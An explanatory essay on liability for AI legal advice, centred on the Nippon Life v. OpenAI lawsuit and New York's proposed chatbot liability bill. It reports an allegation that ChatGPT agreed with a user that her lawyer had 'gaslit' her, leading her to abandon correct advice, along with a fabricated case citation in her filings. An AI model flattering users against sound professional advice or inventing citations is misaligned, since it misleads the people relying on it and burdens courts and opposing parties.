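An assistant should be judged by what happens to the people who use it. A court could randomly offer tenants either its assistant or the usual leaflet and record how many answer the suit on time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in defaults from 40% to 30%, it would need about 360 tenants in each group. The court should also record which tenants used a general chatbot, since many in both groups probably would.

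### The case against OpenAI

In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago over the help ChatGPT had given one of Nippon's opponents. Graciela Dela Torre had claimed disability benefits for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. When Nippon stopped paying, she sued, and in January 2024 she settled and gave up all further claims. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her she had signed a release.

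*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes Nippon's allegations that she then uploaded the lawyer's correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and that ChatGPT agreed he had. Nippon also alleges that she dismissed her lawyers and used the chatbot to write more than 60 filings across two lawsuits. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* counts 21 motions in the original case alone. Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* puts the cost of responding at $300,000.

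The fabricated citation in the filings was a small part of the problem. If the allegations are true, Dela Torre had correct advice from a professional and abandoned it for a chatbot's more agreeable answer. A perfect citation checker would have removed the one fake case but would not have changed the dozens of other filings.

Nippon claims that OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break the settlement, helped her abuse the court process, and practised law without a licence. In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit. It argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and uses no legal knowledge or skill, RTÉ reports. It also called ChatGPT a helpful tool that "advances access to justice". The motion was still pending on 9 October, when Kalish accused the company of taking inconsistent positions.

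That criticism seems a little harsh. A book of legal forms helps readers without any knowledge of their cases, and nobody thinks its publisher conspires with them. The comparison is limited, though, because ChatGPT can respond to a lawyer's email with arguments for the client. Nippon replies that the question is what OpenAI knew and intended, not what ChatGPT did, and alleges that OpenAI knew about the chats because it monitors them. This looks like one of the weaker parts of the case, since monitoring millions of conversations for misuse is quite different from knowing about one woman's settlement.

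The eventual ruling may not settle much. Illinois has a 1917 law against corporations providing legal services, which Kalish considers the obvious fit, but Nippon relied on an older statute about unlicensed individuals. OpenAI could therefore win on the grounds that ChatGPT isn't a person, and another plaintiff could try again under the 1917 law.

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America alleges that OpenAI's terms of use did not prohibit people from using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice until 29 October 2025. Such a clause may protect the company in court, but it shifts responsibility to users without making the chatbot's answers easier to check. Few people read terms of use, and current OpenAI models still gave legal advice when Escher and colleagues tested them.

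### Who should pay for a chatbot's mistakes

New York legislators have considered a more general form of liability. According to its summary, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) would impose liability for damage caused by a chatbot "impersonating certain licensed professionals". Its sponsor, Gonzalez (2026), argues in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* that a person who pretends to be a doctor and makes someone ill is criminally liable, and that chatbots should meet the same standard. The AI committee of the New York State Bar Association, whose members compete with chatbots, supported the bill in *AI No. 1 Memo in Support S7263 A6545* (2026).

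LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that senators amended the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the Rules Committee on 5 June, with no vote by the full Senate.

Critics said the bill covered too much. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) accepts that a chatbot that invents a bar number is a real danger, but argues that the version before the May amendment covered far more than impersonation and left courts to guess where legal information ends and legal practice begins. Strom describes that version as a ban on legal advice from generative AI.

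Both readings present a problem. A law that covered only impersonation would do little about false citations, since none of the litigants' explanations in the rulings involves a chatbot that claimed to be a lawyer. Extending the law to all legal advice would cover false citations, but also almost everything else that people without lawyers use chatbots for.

The argument for some liability is still strong. OpenAI or Google can connect a chatbot to a case database once and benefit every user, while litigants would each have to learn how to look up a case. The companies can also buy access to databases that a tenant can't afford. They now bear little of the cost of a false citation, because the litigant pays the fine and the opponent pays the lawyers. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* similarly treats the Nippon suit as a product liability case because OpenAI met a real demand with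 a system it had not designed to do so safely.

The same article concedes that the demand exists because the legal system fails the people it should protect, which is the best argument against broad liability. Legal aid offices already turn away many eligible people, and a company that faces large claims over free legal answers may stop giving them. If it earned one cent per answer, it would need 30 million answers to cover one claim the size of Nippon's costs. Without those answers, a tenant facing eviction would have no help unless they could afford a lawyer.

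Much therefore depends on what exactly a company is liable for. If it must pay for any bad legal advice, refusing to answer is the safest policy, because no known method reliably detects a misread holding or an overly hopeful view of a claim. If it must pay only when its chatbot presents a non-existent case without having looked it up, the cheapest response is to add the lookup. Liu and colleagues already ask companies to build citation checks into their free chatbots, and to switch to a stronger model for important legal questions. A narrow duty would give the companies a reason to do so, and a citation marked "not found" would be more use to a litigant than a general warning. (Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a separate New York bill requiring accuracy warnings in November, as Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports.)

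A narrow duty would leave opponents like Nippon without a claim against the chatbot's maker for most of what they spend. They would have to rely on courts' existing powers over the litigant, such as awarding costs or restricting further filings, and many litigants can't pay. The unrecovered costs would fall on tenants' and workers' opponents who did nothing wrong, some of whom are small landlords or individuals rather than insurance companies.
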